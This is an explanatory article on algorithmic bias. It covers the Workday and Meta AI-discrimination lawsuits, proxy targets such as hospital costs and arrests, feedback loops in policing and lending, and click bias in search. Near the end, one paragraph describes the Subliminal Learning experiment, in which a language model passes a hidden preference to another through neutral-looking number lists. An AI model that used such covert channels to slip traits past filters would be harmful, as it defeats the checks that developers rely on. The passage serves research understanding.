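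Mobley alleges that software like Workday's can infer race from an applicant's postcode, college and membership of certain groups. His application listed a degree from a historically Black college and his graduation year, 1995, which roughly indicates his age. For disability, he points to the personality tests that some employers require, and says people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on them. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, has asthma and has survived cancer. According to HR Dive (2026), a trade publication, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools use data such as gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery.

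Workday denies that its software discriminates, and no court has found that it does or that any of these details affected an applicant's score. The company told HR Dive in March 2026 that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday said in June that its technology considers only job qualifications and that its own testing confirms the tools do not harm protected groups. Workday also told HR Dive that its customers keep full control of hiring.

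The lender in the postcode example could also truthfully say that its model did not use protected characteristics, so this part of Workday's answer doesn't address the allegation. The point about qualifications doesn't address it either, since a graduation date can indicate both experience and age. Test results showing similar scores for similarly qualified applicants of different ages would be a much better answer.

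The rulings so far have mostly decided which claims may proceed. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims over race, age and disability, which at that stage required only plausible allegations, not proof. She held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software, and accepted as plausible that its tools could detect from Mobley's application that he was Black and over 40. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

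In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which allows other applicants aged 40 and over to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job advert and the application and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend or screen out applicants. Lin replied that Workday had not explained why such ratings don't amount to recommending or screening out applicants. But the standard the plaintiffs had to meet was again low, and the order's only immediate effect was to let them notify potential members.

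On 6 March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. She dismissed Hughes's disability claim because the complaint gave no facts about how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. The plaintiffs then added the allegations about medical leave and treatment, and on 22 June Lin let the claim proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, quote the new complaint as referring to "proxy indicators of illness". The ruling did not decide whether that theory was valid. As a lawyer at Duane Morris pointed out, Workday had argued only that the plaintiffs lacked permission to add it and had not challenged its legal sufficiency. Lin also dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants on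 procedural grounds.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break it up and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to represent much larger classes of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those who joined. It also says applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If the software were causing the rejections, the outcomes would probably differ. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so the court would learn far more from comparing rejection rates by age.

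Such a comparison may be difficult. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the company handed over does not include it. An analyst could estimate ages from graduation years, one of the proxies the plaintiffs complain about, if the records contain them. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

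## Prediction targets that stand in for what matters

The alleged proxies in the Workday case are inputs, but a target variable can be a proxy too. Designers usually have a practical reason for choosing such a target. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients has no direct measure of illness, but it has their bills. A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but it has records of whom the police arrested. An ad platform records clicks rather than interest, and an employer can log keystrokes far more easily than it can measure good work. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how practitioners turn a vague goal into a question they can answer by predicting a variable. Often nobody has observed or measured the quality they care about, so they settle for an approximation.

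### Costs as a measure of illness

Suppose a hospital offers extra nursing support to patients whose care it expects to cost at least 4,000 dollars next year. In group A, care costs 1,000 dollars per chronic condition. In group B it costs 800, because B's members live further from clinics and go less often. A patient from A qualifies with four conditions. Care for a patient from B with four conditions costs 3,200 dollars, so that patient needs a fifth to qualify. If each group has 100 people with four conditions, 50 with five and nobody with more, the hospital offers the support to 150 people from A and 50 from B, although the groups are equally ill.

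The model can do this while predicting every bill exactly. Accuracy makes things worse here. A cruder model that used only each patient's number of conditions would predict the average of the two groups' bills, $3,600 for four conditions and $4,500 for five. It would get every bill wrong but admit patients from both groups at five conditions. To predict the bills exactly, a model has to distinguish the groups, perhaps by address or past spending, and it then ranks B's patients lower because their poorer access to care reduces their bills.

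The discrimination arises because the gap between the target and the goal differs by group. If care cost 800 dollars per condition in both groups, the target would understate everyone's illness equally, and the hospital could compensate by lowering its threshold. Some patients would lose a place because of random billing errors, but neither group would be systematically disadvantaged if the errors were equally common and equally large in both.

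### What Obermeyer and colleagues found

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers extra appointments and dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply similar tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

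The researchers obtained the software's inputs and scores and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely get. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

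At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, about 26 per cent more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black and white patients went on to have nearly equal costs, averaging 35,541 dollars and 34,059 dollars respectively. The software was predicting costs, as its makers had trained it to do. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost 1,801 dollars a year less. Although they were insured, they had not received equal care. The researchers suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black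 patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

Comparing average scores alone would not have revealed the problem. Black patients scored slightly higher on average than white patients, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th. But they were also much sicker, averaging 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2, so their scores should have been even higher.

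To estimate the effect on places, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation relied on how ill people turned out to be, which a hospital cannot know in advance. So the researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

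| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the prediction target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at identifying expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. But the two models were almost equally good at identifying avoidable costs, which the programme has the best chance of reducing.

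Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9 per cent.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, but kept the same inputs and training method. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

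That figure comes from a test, and the paper does not report a change in whom any hospital enrolled. When it was published, the manufacturer and the researchers were still working on a version for release. Predicting cost was also common practice in the industry: a Society of Actuaries review of ten widely used tools had judged them all by how well they predicted costs. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, Obermeyer's team offered other organisations free help to remove bias from their algorithms. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that in 2020 Congress asked a federal health research agency to review the use of race and ethnicity in care algorithms. Neither step shows how many hospitals now use a different target.

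### Arrest as a measure of crime

Obermeyer's team could compare costs with diagnoses and blood tests. Criminal justice has no comparable second record, so both sides of the best-known dispute in the field used arrest records to determine who had reoffended. The dispute was over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and reported that among people who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both claims can be true when base rates differ, as the shortlisting example showed.

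Suppose that in each of two groups, 30 of every 100 people with a certain score are rearrested, so the score looks equally reliable for both. But if the police catch 60 per cent of reoffenders in the first group, whose neighbourhoods they patrol heavily, and 50 per cent in the second, then 50 of every 100 people with that score reoffended in the first group and 60 in the second. The same score therefore overstates the first group's risk relative to the second's. ProPublica's error rates have the same weakness, since some of the people it counted as wrongly rated high risk may have reoffended without being caught. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) quotes a warning by Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell that a model that seems fair on rearrest "could be an unfair predictor of re-offense".

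The size of the distortion in real data is uncertain, and so is its direction for some crimes. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites evidence that policing and arrests focus on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans. But when Fogliato and colleagues studied police reports of violent offences in 16 US states in 2021, they found that racial gaps in the chance of arrest varied in both size and direction with the circumstances of the crime. Arrest is probably a worse proxy for drug offences, which seldom have a victim who calls the police. (Where arrests also decide the next patrols, the data can feed on themselves.)

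Predicting arrests more accurately can make this worse, just as predicting bills more accurately did in the hospital example. A model given a defendant's neighbourhood may predict rearrest better partly because it has learned which neighbourhoods are heavily policed. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives conditions under which removing an input from a model trained on a proxy is guaranteed to improve its predictions of the true outcome. The paper's crime example combines real rearrests with simulated reoffending, because real reoffending is largely unrecorded.

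### Activity scores and protected leave at Meta

In a lawsuit filed in July 2026, twenty-six Meta employees make a similar complaint about measures of work. They allege that the company used AI systems to help select people for about 8,000 layoffs, and that those systems penalised workers who had taken medical, parental or family leave. No court or arbitrator has found that this happened. Meta says people made the decisions.

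The employees' complaint against Meta describes productivity scores based on keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content and messages, and dashboards of how much each employee used AI (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). The employees say these systems kept running while they were away. They claim that many of the scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on protected leave (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). About half of the plaintiffs had taken leave for pregnancy or to care for family.

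The alleged mechanism is that measuring total output lowers the scores of people who take leave. If two people each complete ten tasks a month and one takes four months of parental leave, their totals for the year are 120 and 80. Dividing by months worked gives both a score of ten. *When Neutral AI Metrics Aren't*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Holland & Hart, makes the same point about systems that don't adjust total output for absence. But dividing by months worked would not help an employee whose disability makes them work more slowly. That person may need an individual adjustment, which a formula for the whole workforce is unlikely to provide.

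In a sworn statement, a Meta director said that managers had used documented, neutral criteria, including past performance ratings, tenure and job function, and that AI had not selected anyone. If true, this rebuts the claim that software chose whom to dismiss, but not the allegation, also in the complaint, that AI tools helped produce the performance ratings.

On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He found "serious questions going to the merits" but not a likelihood that the employees would win, and held that later compensation could remedy most of the harm. He was more concerned about four plaintiffs on Meta-sponsored work visas, who might have to leave the country, and ordered the company to explain why it had selected them (Manatt, *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*). By 24 August he was more sceptical. He thought the plaintiffs unlikely to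 get a preliminary injunction and was not persuaded by the record so far that they would succeed (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims*). He suggested that arbitration, where they could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs, was probably a better forum for the claims.

Reuters' *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026) quotes Orrick as saying that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened". They cannot see the scores or how managers used them. The number of plaintiffs is also weak evidence, because Meta cut about a tenth of its workforce. If 2,000 employees had recently taken leave, a selection that ignored leave would still be expected to dismiss about 200 of them. The plaintiffs would need the dismissal rates for comparable people who did and did not take leave, and then evidence that the scores caused any difference. Meta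 holds those records, and arbitration may bring some of them out, but the process is confidential, so other employees might never learn what an audit found.

### Choosing between imperfect targets

Every target is imperfect. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* calls measurement bias inevitable, and *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) accepts that designers often have no alternative to a proxy. Even the count of chronic conditions that improved the hospital software is imperfect, because doctors can only record the conditions they diagnose. If they miss one in five of group B's conditions and none of group A's, a threshold of four recorded conditions admits group A patients who have four conditions but group B patients only when they have five, exactly as the cost threshold did.

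Designers don't have to wait for a perfect target, but that doesn't justify keeping the first one they chose. In Obermeyer's experiment, models trained on different targets had similar overall performance but very different effects on Black patients. The team found this by retraining on data the hospital already had. Designers can do the same with any set of recorded outcomes by training one model per target, then checking whom each model selects and how well it predicts the other outcomes. With less data, they can use a method such as AEquity, which *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested on the same three health targets using a balanced sample of 1,024 patients.

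Ordinary fairness tests can miss bias in the prediction target because they assume the target is accurate. *The Fragility of Fairness* points out that a hiring model can pass them even if it learned from biased reviews. A better check is to compare people from different groups who have equal scores, using evidence that did not go into the target, as Obermeyer's team did with blood tests. A hospital without such evidence could fully examine a random sample of patients, and an employer could ask assessors to judge samples of work without knowing which employees had been on leave.

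When better evidence is unavailable, a designer can still find out how much depends on the missing facts. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, model the measurement process and vary the assumptions about it. In the hospital example, a bill of 3,200 dollars for a patient in group B implies four conditions if care costs 800 dollars per condition, but only about three and a half if it costs 900. The patient deserves a place only under the first assumption, so the hospital needs to learn more about group B's access to care before it relies on the bills.

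A designer should also ask whether the goal itself is right. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses "omitted payoffs", things that matter to the people making a decision but that the target leaves out. The care programmes relied on the assumption that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra help. Some of these patients may be too ill for it to make much difference, while the help could keep patients with fewer conditions out of hospital. Neither bills nor diagnoses show who would benefit most. A hospital could find out by offering some places by lottery and comparing the patients who got one with those who did not.

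## Feedback loops in which decisions choose the next data

A lottery for care places would also show a hospital how the help works for patients its model would not pick. A hospital that helps only the patients its model picks learns how the help works only for them. Most systems have this problem because their decisions affect which data people collect, and engineers train the next version on that data.

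*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) reviews 24 papers on such loops. It sorts the loops into five types according to what the decision changes, and a single lender can have all five.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up | A group that the lender often refuses stops applying |
| Individual | The people themselves | A baker who is refused a loan cannot replace a broken oven, earns less and becomes a worse risk |
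| Feature | The recorded facts about them | A borrower who gets a loan and repays it gains a higher credit score |
| Outcome | The event the model predicts | A lender that expects a default charges more interest, which makes a default more likely |
| Model | The training data | The lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them |

These types of loop call for different remedies. In an individual loop, earlier decisions can leave people worse off and the data can record their situation accurately, so better measurement won't help. A model loop may leave people as they were but give the lender an unrepresentative record of them. The lender can correct for this if it knows how its decisions shaped the record. The best-studied example of a model loop comes from policing.

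### Police patrols as an urn

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, or sometimes who will be involved. The records mix incidents that residents report with incidents that officers discover on patrol. Officers can only discover crime where they go, so forecasts that direct patrols also influence the records used for later forecasts.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this with an urn model from probability theory. Suppose a city has two districts, North and South. The urn contains a red ball for every recorded incident in North and a black ball for every one in South. Before each patrol, the police draw a ball at random, go to the matching district and put the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

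Suppose first that the districts have equal crime, and that each patrol has a 10 per cent chance of discovering an incident. The urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, perhaps because the police used to patrol North more. Of the next 1,000 patrols, about 600 go to North and discover 60 incidents, and 400 go to South and discover 40. The record is now 120 to 80, so North still gets 60 per cent of the patrols. The 100 new incidents are all genuine, and they seem to confirm that North has 50 per cent more crime than South.

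The 60 per cent is an average over many possible histories. In any one city, a few chance discoveries early on can shift the share, and later patrols preserve the shift. Ensign and colleagues cite a theorem that the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of balls. With 60 and 40, the share typically deviates from 60 per cent by about 5 percentage points. With 6 and 4, it typically deviates by about 15 points, and South has a one in four chance of ending up with most of the patrols. If the police had chosen districts by tossing a coin, the recorded shares would have approached 50 per cent from any starting point.

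Suppose a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of discovering an incident in North and an 11 per cent chance in South. Ensign and colleagues take the goal to be patrols in proportion to crime, which would give South 52 per cent of them. But each discovery makes later patrols in the same area more likely, and Ensign and colleagues prove that South's share tends towards 100 per cent.

The proof concerns the very long run, and the drift can be extremely slow. If the record starts at 60 to 40 and then follows the averages, the police would make about 65,000 patrols before the districts had equal shares of the patrols, and would have to record more than 100 trillion incidents before South got 90 per cent. The drift slows because each new ball changes the mix less as the urn fills. It is much faster if the software discards old incidents. If the urn held only about 100 recent incidents at a time, South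 would reach 90 per cent after roughly 26,000 patrols, or a year and a half for a force that makes 50 a day.

Unlike the basic urn, PredPol, a widely sold crime-forecasting product, gave older incidents less weight, using a method borrowed from the study of earthquake aftershocks. It estimated the rate of crime in each place as μ + Σ θω*e*^(−ω*s*), where μ is the place's background rate, the sum runs over past incidents there, and *s* is the time since each one. Each recorded incident therefore raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ, and the effect fades at a speed set by ω. Ensign and colleagues added a similar fading to the urn by giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day, and started it with 609 and 379 recorded incidents from two areas of Oakland, California. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to the first area, but the simulation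 ended up sending all of them there.

### Discounting what patrols find

If 60 per cent of patrols go to North, the police should expect 60 per cent of their discoveries to come from there even if crime is equal. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding each discovered incident with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. In the equal-crime example, the police keep 40 per cent of North's 60 new incidents and 60 per cent of South's 40, which is 24 from each. The urn then holds 84 red balls and 64 black ones, so North's share falls to 57 per cent and keeps falling towards 50. If the chances were 10 per cent in North and 11 per cent in South, the police would keep 24 incidents from North and 26.4 from South, in the same ratio as the chances.

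Discarding records wastes information. A department could instead count every incident but give it less weight the more often officers patrol the area. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. Either approach changes only the data that goes into the software, so a police force could apply it without the vendor's help. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the input to PredPol's published algorithm in this way, its forecasts were still noisy but varied around the correct ratio.

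The correction assumes that a patrol is equally good at discovering crime in every district. If officers search more people in North, a patrol there will discover more crime even if North has no more crime than other districts, and the correction won't remove the difference.

Incidents that residents report also weaken the loop, because they enter the record no matter where the patrols go. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, giving reported and discovered incidents equal weight would send 60 per cent of patrols to the first Oakland area, much closer to the correct 56.7. This assumes that people report crime at the same rate everywhere. Where they don't, reported crime is a flawed target variable and can cause errors even without a feedback loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Bogotá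 by Akpinar and colleagues, in which software trained on simulated victim reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom go to the police.

### Oakland and Los Angeles

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's algorithm on Oakland police drug records. For comparison, they used census data and a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. The estimates were fairly even across Oakland, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents as in the areas outside them.

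Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and recorded which places police would have targeted if they had followed it. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. This part of the study involved no feedback, so it shows only that the algorithm reproduced a skewed record. Lum and Isaac then added a feedback loop by assuming that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. When these extra incidents were added to its data, the algorithm forecast an ever larger gap between the targeted places and the rest.

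Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that drugs were the one kind of crime with a good independent measure to check the records against. About 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The second part of the study doesn't depend on where people take drugs, because extra discoveries would distort even a perfect record. These are good answers about the mechanism, but the 20 per cent figure for extra discoveries is an assumption, and no Oakland officer ever followed the forecasts.

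*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses a trial in which Los Angeles police officers did follow an algorithm's predictions. The trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 target areas, each 500 feet square. The map came at random from either the algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves.

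The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests and crimes inside the target areas both roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell in the third, from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent. The article discloses that Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol, which is a reason to want an independent replication, though random assignment leaves less room for wishful analysis than most designs.

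The trial compared an algorithm with a human analyst, so it cannot show that either was fair. If both sent officers too often to the same neighbourhoods, arrests would look alike on both kinds of day. The trial is also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop, because the two kinds of day alternated within the same divisions and presumably fed the same crime records. Any bias that built up over the months would have affected both. The trial also did not measure stops or searches, and arrests were only 1.6 per cent of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public in a typical year. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and say pessimism may be warranted if software is trained on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

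The two studies are compatible because they used different kinds of records. The Oakland study shows what the algorithm would do with records that depend heavily on where police look, while the Los Angeles study found no short-term harm with records that depend much less on where police look. Neither study followed a real department over years of retraining.

Semsar and colleagues have since simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, using real crime records and eight combinations of settings. Under PredPol's method, police numbers relative to crime became more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight. The same happened in six of the eight under a hotspot map drawn from the previous month's crimes, and PredPol's method was on average fairer than the map in most cases. When trained on aggravated assaults, PredPol's method sent a growing share of officers to Black neighbourhoods, but when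 trained on all crimes, it mostly shifted them towards white ones. The simulation treats the police database as a complete list of crimes, which makes every method look better. Even so, the results suggest that a city that replaces predictive software with simpler maps would still have the feedback loop.

### What a lender never learns

Police can still hear from residents of a district they don't patrol, but a lender cannot observe whether someone who never received a loan would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. Employers face the same problem because they only see the work of people they hired.

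A lender that is too optimistic about a group makes loans, sees the defaults and lowers its estimate, but one that is too pessimistic refuses to lend, never learns whether the applicants would have repaid, and keeps its estimate. A group that starts with a bad or sparse record can therefore stay shut out indefinitely, even if the lender retrains its model every week and has no prejudice against the group. Testing the model on past loans will not reveal the mistake, because those loans include none of the people the lender wrongly refused.

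The direct remedy is to approve some refused applicants at random. Suppose a lender earns 150 dollars on a loan that is repaid and loses 600 on a default, so it breaks even when 80 per cent of borrowers repay. Its model estimates from a few old records that only 70 per cent of one group would repay, so the lender rejects all 1,000 applicants from that group each year. It now approves 100 of them by lottery.

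If the model is right, about 70 of the 100 borrowers repay and 30 default, and the experiment costs 7,500 dollars. If the true repayment rate is 90 per cent, the lender makes 7,500 dollars and learns it has been forgoing about 75,000 dollars a year. A hundred loans are enough to tell these cases apart. The number of repayments would usually fall between 61 and 79 in the first case and between 84 and 96 in the second. Twenty loans would be too few because the likely ranges would overlap.

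A lender that approves some applicants below its cutoff to learn whether they would repay has to choose them at random. If loan officers pick the 100 most promising of 1,000 such applicants, the lender learns little about the other 900, even if the 100 repay. The lender could lower the cost by offering smaller loans, or by holding the lottery only among people just below the cutoff, but then it learns less about larger loans or about people further below the cutoff.

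Borrowers who default are also harmed, because they end up in debt with a worse credit score, which is the feature loop from the table. In other settings, the harm falls on strangers. Courts learn whether defendants reoffend only by releasing them, and few people would accept releasing high-risk defendants at random to improve a dataset.

A simulation by Pagan and colleagues shows how much a little randomness can do. They modelled a website that recommends an item to users it expects to like it, and learns only from the users who get the recommendation. Its errors soon disappeared for the group with more interest in the item. For the other group they persisted much longer, and disappeared eventually only because noisy measurements pushed a few of its members over the threshold by accident. (Search engines and other recommenders have further loops of their own, through clicks and through what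 users come to believe.)

### Models trained on the output of models

Developers of chatbots and image generators collect training data from the web, where a growing share of the text and pictures comes from earlier models. Many also deliberately train one model on another's answers. A skew in the earlier model's output can then become part of the later model's training data.

Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto studied this loop in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), with experiments on classifying images, labelling people's roles in pictures and generating text. They found that how much a bias grows depends on whether a model's outputs resemble random draws from its training data. If they do, the model roughly reproduces the proportions it learned, so the next model trains on similar proportions. The software described earlier, which exaggerated the share of women in cooking pictures, instead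 always gave the most likely answer.

Fresh human data limits how much bias grows when models train on earlier models' output. Suppose women are 60 per cent of the people in human-made pictures of some activity, and each model overstates the share in its training data by 2 percentage points. Each new training set is 20 per cent human-made pictures and 80 per cent output from the previous model. The share of women in the training data levels off at 68 per cent, because 0.8 × (68 + 2) + 0.2 × 60 = 68. The share in the model's output levels off at 70 per cent, 10 points above the share in the human-made pictures. In general, this final gap equals the error per round divided by the human share of the data, here 2 ÷ 0.2. Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit of this form. With 5 per cent human data, the formula gives a gap of 40 points, and with no human data, the share rises until the pictures show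 only women.

Image generators can drift faster because of the guidance setting, which in the earlier example turned odds of 3 to 1 in favour of male engineers into 9 to 1. A second model trained only on the resulting pictures, with the same setting, would raise the odds to 81 to 1 if it still showed men and women equally often without a prompt.

Random sampling doesn't protect small groups. If a group appears in 1 per cent of a model's output and the next developer collects 100 examples at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that the group is missing. A model trained only on those examples can't bring it back. Real datasets are much larger, but they may still contain few examples of, say, elderly women in one trade. In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Sierra Wyllie, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot simulated many generations of models and found that accuracy, fairness and the representation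 of minority groups could all decline, even when the first dataset was unbiased. The losses shrank when they deliberately chose representative batches of training data.

Training on generated data does not always amplify bias. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Tianwei Chen and colleagues replaced increasing shares of the photographs in two standard datasets with pictures from Stable Diffusion, and trained new models on the mixtures. Bias did not rise consistently, and on some tasks it fell. However, they tested only one round of replacement, rather than many generations of models trained on earlier models' output.

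Filtering out objectionable material may not be enough to break the loop. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues made a language model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. This happened only when the two models had the same starting point, as successive versions of one company's model might. A developer who removes every offensive sentence from a model's output therefore cannot assume that the rest is neutral, although the experiment does not show that racial stereotypes spread in the same way.

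The problem also affects recommender systems. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites a study in which recommenders that learned from AI-generated content became more biased based on whether a person or a model had produced an item.

### When loops grow, settle or fade

Many of these examples fit the equation next error = *a* × current error + *b*, where *a* is the share of the current error that remains after a round of decisions and retraining, and *b* is any new error that the round adds.

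If *a* is below 1 and *b* is zero, the error fades. This happens when each round brings in enough evidence that does not depend on earlier decisions. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a website's initial estimate of one group's interest in an item was too low, but every later observation was accurate, so the loop corrected the estimate and the bias went away.

If *a* is below 1 but each round adds an error of *b*, the loop settles at *b* ÷ (1 − *a*). In the mixed training data, 80 per cent of any excess survives and each round adds 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 points, so the excess in the data settles at 1.6 ÷ 0.2, or 8 points. Such a loop is stable in the engineer's sense, but it still disadvantages people. It also looks harmless on a monitoring chart because the excess has stopped growing.

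The urn with equal crime has an *a* of 1, so the starting error stays the same on average. When *a* is above 1, errors grow until something stops them. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform whose users left if it recommended nothing to them, and whose new users tended to resemble those who had stayed. One group fell from 504 of 1,000 users to 89, and then held steady. Speech recognition could lose users in the same way. If it works badly for non-native speakers and they stop using it, the next version would learn from the remaining users' recordings and work even worse for non-native speakers.

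In practice, *a* and *b* change over time. In Baltimore, the gap between Black and white neighbourhoods sometimes narrowed because police attention was moving from one group to the other, and Semsar and colleagues warn that it could have widened again after the 300 days. A remedy can also look successful if it is tested too briefly. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers and found only 24 that had tested a remedy for bias over repeated rounds of retraining or on live users, 22 of them on recommenders. They also cite simulations in which methods that initially reduced bias stopped working after further rounds.

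## Search engines that learn from their users

A search engine collects far more reactions than a lender or a police force. Each search leaves a record of what the user typed, what the engine showed and what the user clicked, and engineers use these records to rank results for later users. In an antitrust case against Google, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described several of the company's systems. One of them, Navboost, counts the clicks each page has received for each query. The former Google engineer Eric Lehman called it "just a big table", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*. Navboost covers 13 months of searches worldwide, which is more data than Microsoft's Bing receives in 17 years. A larger log, Glue, also records the user's location and device, how long they hovered over a link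 and whether they clicked on features such as maps or images. Another system, RankEmbed, learns from search logs and from scores that human raters give to results.

Clicks cost almost nothing to collect, but they are a flawed target variable because they depend on more than how good a result is.

### Why clicks mislead

People usually start at the top of a results page and often stop before the end. Suppose a search for engineers returns two equally relevant profiles, a man's in first place and a woman's in second. Of every 100 users, 60 look at the first and 30 at the second, and half of those who look at a profile click on it. The man's profile gets 30 clicks and the woman's gets 15, so an engine that ranks by clicks keeps his first. Even a much better profile in second place could not overtake his, because it would only tie at 30 clicks if everyone who looked at it clicked.

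Researchers call this position bias. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) corrects for it by dividing a result's clicks by the chance that a user saw it. Here, 30 ÷ 0.6 and 15 ÷ 0.3 both equal 50. The method works because expected clicks equal the chance of being seen multiplied by the result's appeal to those who see it, so the division leaves only the appeal.

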